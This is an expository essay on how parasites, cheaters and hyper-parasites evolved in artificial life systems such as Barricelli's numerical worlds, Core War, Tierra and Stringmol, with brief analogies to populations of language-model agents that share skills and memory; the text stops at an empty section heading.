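# Exploitation in artificial life ecosystems and what it suggests about populations of AI agents

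## Digital ecosystems and the terms needed to describe them

Artificial life is a field that studies living processes by building systems with some of the same properties, usually in software. Its first conference took place at Los Alamos in 1987, though its earliest experiments date from 1953. One branch studies digital ecosystems, which are populations of small programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer, change a little in the copying, and compete for the memory and processor time they need to make more copies. Biologists value these populations because they evolve quickly and an experimenter can run the same history again from the start.

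In many digital ecosystems, some programs came to live off others, and in several of them nobody had planned this. People now run populations of AI agents built on language models, which also copy from one another and compete. How far the older experiments are a guide to these newer populations is an open question, and answering it requires a few terms.

### Digital organisms and how they evolve

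A digital organism is a program that lives in a simulated computer and competes with others for memory and processor time. Its genome is its own list of instructions. In Avida, the most widely used platform, an organism runs its instructions in sequence, and some of them copy the genome, line by line, into a new stretch of memory (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*). Avida is designed to make occasional copying errors, in which a random instruction replaces the correct one, and the offspring runs with the error. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* (Adami, 2002) compares processor time to the carbon source that bacteria consume in a Petri dish, since a program that receives none cannot run or copy itself.

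Evolution requires copying, variation among the copies, inheritance of the differences, and selection, which means that some of the differences affect how many further copies appear. None of these conditions is specific to biology. In a 1954 paper now available in English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026), the Italian-Norwegian scientist Nils Aall Barricelli concluded that if evolution is a statistical process, it should apply to any elements that reproduce and mutate, including numbers. Such an element is called a replicator, which is anything that gets copied and passes its features on to the copies.

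Copying alone is not enough for evolution. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) gives the example of computer viruses and worms, which copy themselves very well but do not evolve. Variation is hard to arrange in software because, as *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* explains, working programs are such a tiny share of possible programs in most programming languages that a random change nearly always breaks the program. An experimenter who wants evolution therefore has to design a language that tolerates random changes, and that design is one of the choices that may affect later results.

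Fitness, the measure of success in a digital ecosystem, is built in when the experimenter scores the organisms and emergent when the programs that get copied most become common. Tierra, the system in which the biologist Thomas Ray first saw programs borrow one another's copying code, had emergent fitness because the only pressure was to copy fast. Avida adds built-in fitness by granting extra processor time to organisms that perform logical operations on binary numbers, which speeds up their reproduction. The version that Adami describes rewards 78 operations. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) filled several simulated environments with random programs, set no explicit measure of fitness, and still saw self-copying programs arise.

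The distinction affects what we can infer from an outcome. Adami warns that modellers tend to adjust their parameters until something interesting happens, so that you often "get what you select for". A parasite that appears because the experimenter rewarded parasitism is no evidence that parasites arise unaided. If one appears without the experimenter scoring any behaviour, the explanation has to lie in the rules of the world, and one can ask whether other worlds have those rules too.

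### Exploitation without intention

Exploitation here means a gain that comes from another's loss, whether or not it is intended. A program of forty instructions has no plans, but its copies may multiply because they use up processor time that another program would have used.

A parasite uses a host's machinery to copy itself or gain resources, and gives nothing back. A flu virus, for example, cannot copy its own genes, so the cell it infects copies them and may die as a result. An organism that exploits parasites is a hyper-parasite.

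A cheater benefits from others' cooperation without contributing to it. Baker's yeast, for example, releases an enzyme that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars, and much of the product drifts to neighbouring cells. A yeast cell that makes no enzyme eats the sugar its neighbours release and saves the resources it would have used to make the enzyme.

In mimicry, an organism or program benefits by resembling something that others have reason to trust, avoid or help. Many hoverflies, for example, are striped like wasps but have no sting. Birds that have learned to avoid wasps also avoid these hoverflies, and so miss a safe meal. The wasps are harmed too, because their stripes become a less effective warning as hoverflies become more common.

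Parasitism can occur only where outsiders can operate a host's machinery, cheating only where a shared benefit reaches those who did not contribute, and mimicry only where somebody acts on appearances. Researchers use these terms loosely. For instance, Fortuna and colleagues call Ray's parasites in Tierra "cheaters", but "parasite" is the better word because those programs ran their hosts' copying code.

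Exploitation usually changes over time. When a parasite harms its hosts, hosts that resist it leave more copies, and once resistant hosts are common, parasites that can get past the resistance do better. Two populations coevolve when each evolves in response to the other. Coevolution is an arms race if each side's improvements select for counter-improvements in the other.

### Barricelli's numbers

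Barricelli ran his first experiments in the spring of 1953 on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Taylor and Bianchi (2026), in *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's “Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione”*, know of no publication on computational evolution or artificial life earlier than Barricelli's “Esempi Numerici”. It was published in Italian in a journal that closed ten years later, and it was still little known when the field took shape in the 1980s.

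The organisms in Barricelli's *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962) are patterns of whole numbers in a row of squares. Each row is one generation and determines the row below it. A number *n* moves *n* squares, to the right if positive and to the left if negative. If it arrives directly below a square that held a different number *m*, a second copy of *n* appears *m* squares from where *n* started.

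A pair 1, −1 with empty squares on both sides doubles in one step. The 1 moves one square to the right and lands below the −1, so a second 1 appears one square to the left of the first 1's old position. The −1 moves one square to the left and lands below the 1, so a second −1 appears one square to the right of the first −1's old position. The next row reads 1, −1, 1, −1. If two different numbers land in the same square, the square stays empty or, under one of several mutation rules, receives a new number.

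A number on its own can therefore move but not reproduce. Barricelli chose rules that required partnership for reproduction because he believed that genes had begun as independent replicators and later formed partnerships.

The same rules also allowed parasites to arise. He started a small run, 80 squares wide and 100 generations long, by tossing coins. A pattern six squares long arose that, when alone, lost its numbers one by one until nothing remained. Beside the pair 1, −1, it reproduced normally while the pair gradually disappeared. No rule described a parasite, but the rules made patterns depend on their neighbours without requiring them to return the help they received.

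On the Princeton machine, Barricelli's worlds had 512 squares and a run could last more than 5,000 generations. He reports that parasites often ended an experiment by destroying their hosts and then dying out because they had none left. Other runs stalled when one primitive pattern filled the whole row within a few hundred generations. Collisions then stopped producing mutations, and nothing further happened.

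Barricelli got past both problems by varying conditions from place to place. He applied different mutation rules in different stretches of the row, ran several rows in parallel with slightly different rules of reproduction, and swapped segments between them every 200 or 500 generations. This is an early use of spatial structure, in which individuals interact only with neighbours and leave offspring nearby, so a parasite that ruins one region does not necessarily ruin them all. He admitted that he did not fully understand why this worked. When he tried the idea again with other combinations of rules, it failed more often than not, which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from the runs that succeeded.

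The finding that parasites arise is better supported than the cure. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt Barricelli's one-dimensional worlds, list among his results patterns that can replicate only in the presence of a host, which may survive or die. Their paper, *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, also describes a later experiment in which he changed how fitness was determined. Two patterns that competed for the same location played a simple board game called TacTix, using strategies encoded in their numbers, and the winner could reproduce. This experiment had a built-in score, skill at TacTix, whereas the parasites in the earlier runs arose without one.

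### Darwin and Core War

Self-copying programs next appeared in a game that Vyssotsky, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, invented in August 1961. Players loaded rival programs into one shared area of computer memory, usually 10,000 locations. Vyssotsky and two colleagues, McIlroy and Morris, recalled the game in a letter, *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971). A program could probe a location, kill whatever it found there, and claim free space for a copy of itself. Each species of program had up to twenty protected locations, and a probe that touched one of them handed control to the program under attack.

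In some rounds, populations rose and fell in rotation, as a species that had grown at a second one's expense became vulnerable to a third. The game ended after a couple of weeks, when Morris wrote a 44-cell program that adjusted its point of attack until it found one that worked, then used the same point on the next victim and passed the setting on to its offspring. Apart from that one setting, all the variation came from the players, who read each other's code after every round and rewrote their own.

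The computer columnist A. K. Dewdney popularized the idea in May 1984 as Core War. Two programs start at random positions in a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. They take turns executing one instruction each, and a program loses when it reaches a cell that the machine cannot execute. The usual attack is to write such a cell into the opponent's path. *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a project in which language models write the programs, explains that they can fight because the memory does not separate code from data, so any program can read, overwrite or run any cell.

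The Core War contestant Imp is a single instruction that repeatedly copies itself into the next memory cell. If it overwrites part of a longer program, that program may execute Imp's instruction on its next turn, and its share of processor time then runs a second Imp. This is close to parasitism, and it requires only one line of code and shared memory without protection between programs. But Imp's copies are exact, so no evolution took place inside the machine in Core War as people played it.

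### Coreworld

*Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) describes a simulator, called Coreworld in the later literature, that kept the memory and the ten instructions of Core War. It had no players or score, and no human chose the winners. Each address had a small supply of computing resource that refilled at a fixed rate, slowly in a "desert" and fast in a "jungle". The copying instruction sometimes altered what it copied, and the simulator started new threads of execution at random places.

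Every human-designed program, including the Core War contestants, died out after a number of generations. Later researchers disagree somewhat about why. Adami blames the open memory, in which programs overwrote their neighbours whenever they copied themselves, so whole populations soon collapsed. Fortuna and colleagues blame mutation, which produced too many unstable organisms for scientific experiments. Both explanations seem right, since a program that needs every one of its lines fails when any line is overwritten or mutated.

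Coreworld's hand-written programs were too fragile to study, as is usually said of all its programs, but the system also produced robust structures that nobody had designed. In one rich environment, after about 100,000 updates, two instructions had spread to fill more than a third of the memory: MOV, which copies an instruction, and SPL, which starts an extra thread of execution. The MOVs copied both instructions, the SPLs kept both running, and the mixture survived damage that would have stopped any hand-written program.

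This mixture had no clear boundaries. It spread and blended with whatever it met, without making a true copy of itself. Rasmussen and colleagues concede that in such a world it is difficult to tell two organisms apart, or an organism from its surroundings. Without separate individuals, it is impossible to identify a host or a parasite. In Tierra, Ray addressed this problem by giving each program a block of memory that others could not write to, and clear cases of exploitation soon followed.

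### The question for every case

Barricelli's parasites depended on a rule about neighbouring numbers, and Imp's captures depended on memory that any program could overwrite. Both conditions were design choices. For each later experiment, we need to ask which features of the set-up made the exploitation possible and whether a population of AI agents shares them. An AI agent here means a language model connected to tools and memory that carries out tasks over many steps. A result that depends on a design choice with no counterpart among such agents is a simulation artifact.

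The comparison also depends on whether humans control selection. Humans decide which AI systems are copied in what may be called a breeder scenario, while copying and selection happen outside their control in an ecosystem scenario.

Behaviour can pass between AI agents even though most of them do not reproduce line by line as digital organisms do. Agents can read what others have written to a shared memory. They or their developers can copy prompts and skills (stored instructions for a task) that worked elsewhere, and developers can train one model on another's output. These are all forms of social learning, which means acquiring behaviour by copying others instead of working it out alone.

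## Tierra: parasites that borrow another program's copying code

Thomas Ray, then at the University of Delaware, started Tierra from a single hand-written program that could only copy itself. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) reports that parasites evolved from it, followed by hosts that resisted them, programs that exploited the parasites, groups that could reproduce only together, and cheaters that lived off the groups.

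### Protected memory, open code

Tierra is a simulated computer, and its programs are only data to the real machine that runs it. Ray wanted this separation partly for safety, because machine code that evolved on real computers might turn into viruses that kept changing and were hard to remove. The simulated memory, which he calls the soup, holds 60,000 instructions.

The programs use a language of 32 instructions, each five bits long. Ray kept the language small by leaving out numbers. Core War has about 100 billion instructions by Ray's count, rather than the apparent ten, because its instructions contain numerical addresses. In a set that large, a random change is unlikely to produce anything useful.

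Tierra's programs can't use numeric addresses, so they refer to places in memory with templates, which are short strings made up of two instructions, 0 and 1, that do nothing when executed. A jump followed by 0001 makes the system search outward in both directions for the nearest 1110, its complement, and execution continues from there. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind by complementary shape wherever they meet. The search limit is generally 200 to 400 instructions, which is far enough to reach well beyond the program that started the search.

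Each program has sole permission to write in its own block of memory, and in a second block while it builds an offspring there. This protects programs from the overwriting that was common in Coreworld. Any program may still read or run the code of any other.

Every program has its own simulated processor, and a component called the slicer runs each one in turn for a short time. If all turns are equally long, short programs have an advantage because they have fewer instructions to copy. Making turns proportional to program length removes this advantage, since a program half as long needs half the steps and receives half the time. Ray could choose either setting, or one that favoured long programs.

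When memory is about 80 per cent full, another component, the reaper, starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and rise as others die. A program that causes an error usually moves up a place, so old and faulty programs tend to die first. A dead program's code stays in memory until a new program takes the space.

Tierra flips about one random bit for every 10,000 instructions executed, and about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Counting only copying errors, an 80-instruction program makes a faulty copy once in every 12 to 31 attempts. Instructions also occasionally give the wrong result, for example by adding two to a number instead of one.

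### One flipped bit

The ancestor is 80 instructions long, and 48 of those are the 0s and 1s of its templates. Ray wrote it to debug the simulator and gave it no ability except copying itself. It first finds the templates that mark its beginning (1111) and its end (1110) and subtracts their addresses to get its length. It then requests a free block of that length and calls its copy procedure, which begins at the template 1100 and copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time. Finally, it executes an instruction that gives the new program its own processor, and goes back to request another block.

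The first copy takes 839 steps, and each later copy takes 813. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 copies fill the memory to the level at which the reaper starts removing programs.

Instruction 42 is the third symbol of the template 1100. If a mutation flips its lowest bit, the 0 becomes a 1 and the template becomes 1110, which marks the end of the program. A program born with this mutation reaches the false end marker before the real one and measures itself as 45 instructions long. It requests a block of memory for 45 instructions and copies only instructions 0 to 44, so its offspring has no copy procedure.

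Ray named the offspring 45aaa, after its length and order of discovery. It cannot reproduce alone. When it calls the copy procedure, the search finds no 1100 in its own code and continues into neighbouring programs. If one of them has a copy procedure within range, 45aaa's processor runs that procedure. The processor still holds 45aaa's address and length, so the borrowed code copies 45aaa and then returns control to it.

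A single bit flip can produce such a mutation. Each template symbol is encoded in five bits. Flipping any one of four of these bits turns the symbol into some other instruction and ruins the template, but flipping the remaining bit turns it into the other template symbol, which leaves a working template with a different meaning. Parasites typically emerged within the first few million instructions of a run.

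45aaa does its hosts little direct harm. It runs their code during its own turns, so they lose no processor time and suffer only from competition, which is strong where all turns are equally long. According to figures in Ray's companion paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the ancestor spends ten steps on each instruction it copies, so a program of 45 instructions saves about 350 steps per offspring compared with the ancestor. Ray (1996), in *Ecological Evolution*, names two resources that digital organisms can exploit in one another, processor time and the information in their code, and 45aaa takes only the information.

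### Resistance, capture and cheating

In some freely evolving runs, programs 79 instructions long dominated the memory for long periods, and parasites kept appearing without spreading. Ray tested one of these programs, 79aab, by placing a single parasite, 45aaa, between two copies. The parasite reproduced a little and soon disappeared. When he repeated the test with the ancestor as host, parasite and host coexisted indefinitely in a stable cycle.

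Parasites 51 instructions long occasionally overcame the resistance. The one that succeeded in Ray's tests, 51aao, descended directly from 45aaa and had seven instructions of unknown origin in place of instruction 39. It entered a stable cycle with 79aab. Fourteen other programs of the same length failed to invade, so length alone does not explain its success.

The seven instructions may have come from another program. Ray found that parasites copy inaccurately and move pieces of code around, probably because a template search matches living, dead and half-built programs. Once a community was complex enough, this shuffling kept evolution going even without random bit flips.

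The hyper-parasite 80gai is the same length as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. It can reproduce alone. If a parasite calls its copy procedure, the procedure ends by jumping into 80gai's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. The parasite's processor then runs the code that measures 80gai, which replaces the parasite's address and length in that processor with 80gai's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of 80gai. The hyper-parasite gains processor time this way only from programs that run its code.

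Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, ending an arms race in which hosts had evolved resistance and parasites had evolved a way around it. The extinction also left the computer's memory full of closely related programs. Under these conditions, programs appeared that could reproduce only in groups.

One program, 61acg, must return to its own beginning after each copy, which it does by jumping to a template that marks the end of a program. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands near the end of that neighbour, and execution continues into the start of 61acg. Without such a neighbour, the return fails. Ray calls this cooperation, although the neighbour seems to lose very little from it.

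The benefit of passing jumps through a neighbour appears to be a shorter program. 61acg is 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because its templates have three symbols instead of four. Three symbols allow only eight different templates, but a program that jumps through a neighbour can use some of them for two purposes.

The cheater 27aab sits between two of these cooperating programs. When execution runs off the end of the upper one, it enters 27aab, which loads its own address and length into the processor. 27aab then passes control to the lower program, past the step where that program would have measured itself, so the lower program copies 27aab. The cheater depends on how the groups pass control but captures processors much as a hyper-parasite does, and Ray also calls it a hyper-hyper-parasite. According to Ray, the sequence from the first parasite to the cheater took about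 a billion executed instructions.

### Population cycles and the diversity experiment

Ray set the mutation rate to zero and allowed only exact copies so that he could study how these programs affected one another's numbers without further evolution. The host and parasite populations rose and fell in turn. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copy procedure within range. Their calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered.

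The Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey, produce the same pattern. *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation*, a dissertation, produced similar cycles by adding a specially designed predator to Tierra. Although this predator did not evolve there, the cycles support the idea that dependence on a victim is enough to cause them.

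Hosts of different lengths also competed with one another. Ray ran a 79-instruction program against a series of longer ones. Programs of 80 and 81 instructions coexisted with it in stable cycles, while a 93-instruction program died out after about 6 million instructions had run. An 89-instruction program that needed about 40 per cent more steps than normal to copy itself died out in under a million.

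In a larger experiment, Ray started a community with hosts of 20 different lengths and ran it for 30 million instructions. Only the eight shortest remained. He then started the same community again and added a single type of parasite, 45aaa. After 30 million instructions, the parasite and 15 types of host remained.

Ray tentatively suggests that 45aaa acted as a keystone parasite. In ecology, a keystone species has an unusually large effect on which other species survive, often because it holds back the strongest competitors. The comparison involves only one community of hosts and one parasite, but it shows that a parasite can reduce the number of offspring that individual hosts produce and still help preserve the variety of hosts.

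### What the exploitation depended on

Ray points out that he did not program the interactions, but he also writes that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions are possible, including parasitism. The clearest case is the open-execution rule, which allowed 45aaa to run its neighbour's code. 45aaa also needed a search that could cross program boundaries and a neighbour whose copy procedure had the same template. Programs shared the template because they all descended from one ancestor.

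The same rule made hyper-parasites possible, because a program that runs another program's code gives that code control of its processor. Similarly, an AI agent that uses a skill written by someone else saves itself the work of solving the task, but gives the skill's author some influence over what it does next.

Open execution can also let programs help each other. Ray split the ancestor by hand into two incomplete programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, each with part of the copying code that the other lacked. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable population. Ray did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved on their own.

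*Visualizing Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes* (Bedau and Brown, 1999) studies Evita, a simpler relative of Tierra in which programs cannot run one another's code. This prevents parasitism and everything that builds on it. Evolution in Evita mostly produces shorter programs and faster copying loops, which suggests that programs can evolve greater efficiency without exploitation. But Evita also differs from Tierra in placing its programs on a grid, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of stopping programs from running one another's code.

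Selection for small size also affected Tierra's results. When programs get equal turns, a parasite benefits from all the code it leaves out, and Ray reports that small parasites proliferated under this setting. He studied the ecology in detail only in such communities. The social forms probably depended on the setting too, since he attributes their advantage to their shorter code. The hyper-parasite 80gai is no shorter than the ancestor, so it depended on selection for small size only indirectly, because that selection made parasites plentiful.

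Parasites may be able to arise without that selection. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish analysed a run in which a program's turns were proportional to its length. A 45-instruction program, the same length as Ray's first parasite, appeared within about two million executed instructions. Under that setting, leaving out the copy procedure brings little or no gain in speed, so such programs would probably appear but not do as well.

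The social forms also required similar programs to be next to each other in memory. MacTierra, a version of Tierra for Apple computers, has a setting that places offspring close to their parents. According to its notes, this setting could affect the evolution of social programs, but nobody has worked out the full effects.

These dependencies are hard to test within Tierra. Pachepsky, Taylor and Jones, in *Mutualism Promotes Diversity and Stability in a Simple Artificial Ecosystem*, agree that most of Tierra's interesting results came from interactions between organisms, particularly parasitism. But they argue that the system is too complicated, and controlled comparisons in it too difficult, to support general conclusions. Stringmol, a later system with different copying rules, lets researchers examine how much the results depended on Ray's design.

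### How novelty runs out

Ray hoped that programs in Tierra would diversify as animals did in the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major groups appeared in a geologically short time. He expected organisms to be the main source of new challenges for one another, so that each adaptation would change the conditions for the rest and keep evolution going. In the runs that researchers have examined, this process slowed or stopped.

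When selection favored small size, the programs shrank to a minimum length and stayed there. Ray repeated one run several times, changing only the random number generator's seed. The programs stopped shrinking at 30 instructions in some runs and at 27 or 22 in others, however long the runs continued. A 22-instruction program needed 146 steps to copy itself, compared with the ancestor's 839. The runs that stuck at 30 had evidently reached a design that no small change could improve, although better designs existed.

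As the programs shrank, exploitation became rarer. Ray (1995) compared four versions of the instruction set and found that parasites generally died out about halfway through the runs. They lasted longer in the two versions where programs shrank only moderately, and they persisted in a run with a lower mutation rate, where programs shrank more slowly. Ray concluded that interactions between programs evolve less easily once the code is very compact. If so, selection for efficiency gradually removed the interactions he had counted on to keep evolution going.

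The mutation rate involves a similar trade-off. Ray found that programs shrank fastest when mutation affected one individual in four per generation. Above that rate, many populations died out because too few offspring were accurate copies. Populations had the greatest variety of coexisting programs, many of them parasites, at half or a quarter of that rate.

Some novelty did appear late. In one run of 15 billion instructions, a program evolved a trick programmers call unrolling the loop. It copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, which reduced the steps needed to copy each instruction from ten to six. It also evolved a way to double its share of processor time. Ray did not examine this run in detail, so it is unclear how many other innovations it contained.

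In runs without selection for small size, Ray describes communities that stayed near the ancestor's length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions and then, within another one or two million, gave way to programs 400 to 800 instructions long. Two communities eventually died after their genomes had grown much longer. The mutation rate per instruction had stayed the same, so hardly any program of that length could produce an accurate copy.

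Longer programs were not necessarily more complex. Standish measured complexity by how much of a program's code affects its behaviour, which he defined as how it interacts with each of the other programs. A position in the code counts only if some mutation there changes that behaviour. His run lasted 6 billion instructions, and program length had risen from 80 to 526 instructions by 1.4 billion. In the ancestor, 62 of the 80 positions affected behaviour, compared with 28 of 397 in a program that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions.

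Standish found no increase in complexity over the run of 6 billion instructions. He allows that the run was not especially long and that a different definition of behaviour would give different values. Still, his result agrees with the field's usual view, which *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) summarizes by saying that Tierra's evolution "eventually peters out".

*Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* contrasts Tierra with Avida, where organisms do not interact directly and the designers reward predefined tasks to keep evolution from stagnating. In Tierra, interactions between programs created new tasks, but the supply of these was apparently limited too.

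### Separating adaptation from luck

An observer can't easily tell whether evolution in a population has stalled. New genotypes (versions of the code) keep appearing even when none is an improvement, because mutations in unused instructions don't affect behaviour. Some become common by luck, which biologists call drift.

Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, proposed measuring adaptation by evolutionary activity, which they define as the rate at which a population absorbs useful genetic innovations. The method gives each genotype a counter, which in Bedau and Brown's version grows at every time step by the genotype's share of the population. A genotype that makes up half the population for 100 steps reaches 50, and one that never exceeds a few copies stays close to zero. The counter stops growing when the genotype dies out.

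A high counter suggests that a genotype is well adapted, but the genotype may just have been lucky. To measure how high a counter can get by luck alone, researchers run a second population called a neutral shadow. Each time a program in the real population reproduces or dies, a randomly chosen program in the shadow does the same. Mutations occur at the same rate in both populations, but in the shadow a program's genotype has no effect on whether it reproduces or dies.

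Bedau and Brown applied this to Evita, with about 1,600 programs on a grid. Apart from the ancestor, which had a head start, the highest counters in the real population were about a thousand times higher than the highest in the shadow, too large a gap for drift to explain. When they examined the code behind the high counters in several runs, they found shorter programs or faster copying loops. In one case, seven genotypes rose together because they shared an improvement and differed only at a position that had no effect.

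*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) used the comparison to classify whole systems. Here a genotype's counter records its age. The paper looked for the counter value at which a genotype is equally likely to come from the real population or the shadow, and treated higher values as evidence of adaptation. In Ecolab, another simulated ecosystem, *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* found this crossing point at 50 individuals. Earlier studies had used an arbitrary threshold of ten.

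The classification uses three quantities. Diversity is the number of genotypes present. New activity is the sum of the counters that have just reached the threshold, divided by diversity, and it indicates whether adaptations are still arriving. Mean activity is the average counter value. For new and mean activity, the classification uses only the excess over the shadow's values.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
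|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptation | limited | zero | zero | All neutral shadows; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2: limited adaptation | limited | positive | limited | Echo at moderate mutation rates with frequent interactions |
| 3: unlimited adaptation | keeps growing | positive | limited | The fossil record since the Cambrian |

Echo is a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. It never reached class 3, and Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system had. The fossil record has no neutral shadow, so they assumed that any family of organisms that left fossils must have been reasonably well adapted. This makes the contrast with nature less secure than it looks in the table.

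They did not classify Tierra, and Bedau and Brown mention only preliminary studies of it. The evidence that Tierra stalls therefore comes mainly from measurements of program length, complexity and the presence of parasites.

Researchers still use activity statistics, but the results depend on how they calculate them. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of evolving patterns in a simulated continuous medium, compared several versions of its world. Two had significantly more activity than the basic version, but dividing activity by the total amount of matter reversed the order. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that its activity values also depend on how often the population is sampled.

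The totals also do not distinguish exploitation from other kinds of success, since a parasite that spreads raises activity just as a more efficient host does. Graphs of the individual counters may help. Bedau and Brown suggest that coordinated wiggles in several counters can indicate that host and parasite numbers are affecting each other.

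## Stringmol and random-code soups: whether parasites depend on the design

Tierra's first parasites depended on the rule that any program could run another's code. Programs reproduce differently in Stringmol, a system from the University of York, where a program copies whichever program binds to it. Parasites appeared in Stringmol too, almost as soon as the runs began.

### Programs that copy their partners

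A Stringmol program is a string of symbols drawn from a set of 33. Seven are instructions, which copy a symbol, move pointers, repeat a loop or cut a string. The other 26 are the letters of the alphabet, which do nothing by themselves but help strings bind. The probability that two strings bind depends on how closely a stretch of one matches a stretch of the other. Each letter matches the letter 13 places away, so A matches N, and each instruction matches itself.

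When two strings bind, one of them runs. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) began each simulation with copies of a hand-written string of 65 symbols. This string copies its partner one symbol at a time, then cuts the copy free. If R is the string that runs and C is its partner, the reaction is R + C → R + C + C. At first the partner is another R, so the population grows. The copying instruction occasionally changes, adds or drops a symbol. Every string also has a small, fixed chance of decaying, so a type that no other string copies eventually disappears.

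The experimenters did not score the strings, so fitness emerged from the strings' interactions. The set-up resembles the "RNA world", a hypothetical stage before cells in which RNA molecules copied one another. In such a world, copying others and getting copied are separate abilities. A string's copying code benefits its partners, but the string itself multiplies only if others can bind to it.

A string P is a parasite of a string R if R copies P but P cannot copy R. The definition applies to a pair of strings because a parasite of one replicator may itself copy a different one, as Stepney and Hickinbotham point out in *What is a Parasite?* (2021). They test each pair by running the reaction both ways round, with no mutation, guaranteed binding and room for every product. Without these conditions, a string might look like a parasite just because one copy went wrong.

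### Extinction and survival

Earlier Stringmol experiments used well-mixed populations, in which any string could meet any other, and these populations soon died out. A string that loses its copying code is shorter, so a replicator finishes copying it sooner. Such strings multiply until few replicators are left to copy anything, and then decay removes the rest. A Stringmol replicator cannot copy another replicator while it is copying a parasite, so parasites harm their hosts much more than 45aaa did in Tierra.

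In the 2021 experiment, strings occupied a grid of 12,500 cells. A string could bind only to strings in the eight cells around it, and each copy needed an empty cell nearby. Of 20 runs, 12 went extinct and 8 were still running after two million time steps. The extinctions happened early, when fast-copying parasites overran the replicators before any lasting spatial pattern had formed.

In the runs that lasted, replicators advanced into empty space in waves, and parasites multiplied behind them. Parasites could destroy the replicators at the back of a wave without reaching those at the front, and a local collapse left space that other replicators could fill. Hickinbotham and colleagues describe the earlier well-mixed extinctions without counting them, so it is unclear how much the grid improved the chance of survival. They also cite simpler models of the RNA world in which spatial patterns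 preserve populations that would die out if well mixed.

### How one population defended itself

Populations grew in the surviving runs even though copying mostly became slower. To find out why, the researchers traced the most common reactions in run 2 instruction by instruction.

The first change affected binding. The original replicator had two complementary binding sites. A parasite needed only one of them to bind to a replicator, and parasites with the same site did not bind to each other. Later replicators used a site that matched itself, so a parasite that could bind to a replicator could also bind to another parasite. While two parasites are bound together, they make no copies and neither can occupy a replicator.

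Replicators in run 2 also evolved what the researchers call self-scan. Before copying its partner, a replicator overwrote itself with its own code, which normally left it unchanged. This delayed every copy, which reduced the advantage parasites had from being shorter. For example, if copying takes one step per symbol, a replicator with 60 symbols copies a 20-symbol parasite three times as fast as it copies another replicator. If it first takes 60 steps to overwrite itself, the times become 80 and 120 steps, and the parasite is copied only one and a half times as fast. Self-scan also roughly doubled the mutation rate, because it used the error-prone copying instruction.

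The third defence was a check on the partner's code. The replicator passed control to its partner before reaching its own copying loop. A partner of the same kind had an instruction, the toggle, that passed control back, so copying went ahead. A short parasite without the toggle kept control and ran its own code, so the replicator never copied it. The pair also stayed bound for a long time, which kept the parasite away from replicators that had no such check.

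The paper traces only run 2 in this detail, but self-matching binding sites, self-scan and detours through the partner's code appeared in all the runs. In some runs, the dominant strings formed pairs in which A copied B and B copied A, although neither could copy its own kind.

### Parasites that inherit the toggle

The toggle check worked only briefly. A replicator has both the toggle and the copying loop, and a mutation can delete the loop but leave the toggle, producing a parasite that passes the check from the moment it appears. Older parasites had never had the toggle and would have had to acquire it by mutation.

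Nearly all the parasites that the researchers traced in Stringmol were mutants of replicators, and the few separate parasite lineages were short-lived. In Tierra, by contrast, the parasite that overcame resistance descended from an earlier parasite. Hickinbotham and colleagues still call the process in Stringmol an arms race, but an unusual one, because the counter-improvements came from the hosts' own mutants. They mention laboratory experiments with RNA in which one parasite lineage persisted and kept evolving, while others arose from mutated hosts and soon vanished.

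In Stringmol, a replicator can easily become a parasite. A single copying error can shift a pointer, so that a string copies only part of its partner or cuts the product in the wrong place. Whole blocks of code can disappear or move this way, although the designers programmed only changes to single symbols. A system with rarer deletions would presumably produce fewer parasites of this kind.

Replicators in run 2 evolved more checks in response. By the time parasites were nearly extinct, with 323 of 5,671 reactions (just under 6 per cent) parasitic, a partner had to pass two further tests of its code before it was copied. A mutant could still inherit everything it needed, but keeping that much code left it hardly shorter than a replicator, so it gained little speed.

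Once parasites were rare, the checks brought little benefit, and selection again favoured efficiency. Replicators lost some of their defences and became shorter, and new parasites appeared. When the dominant replicator reacted with one of these parasites, it attached the end of its own code to the parasite instead of copying it, leaving a short fragment that could not copy itself. The parasite could then bind to such fragments, help make more of them, and use them to get itself copied.

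In Tierra, selection for short programs eventually made parasites rarer, whereas in Stringmol, parasites led replicators to become longer and slower, at least while the threat lasted. Both systems favoured programs that took less time to copy, so that preference alone does not determine whether parasites persist. This also depends on whether hosts can evolve ways to reduce the parasites' advantage.

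### An argument that parasites are inevitable

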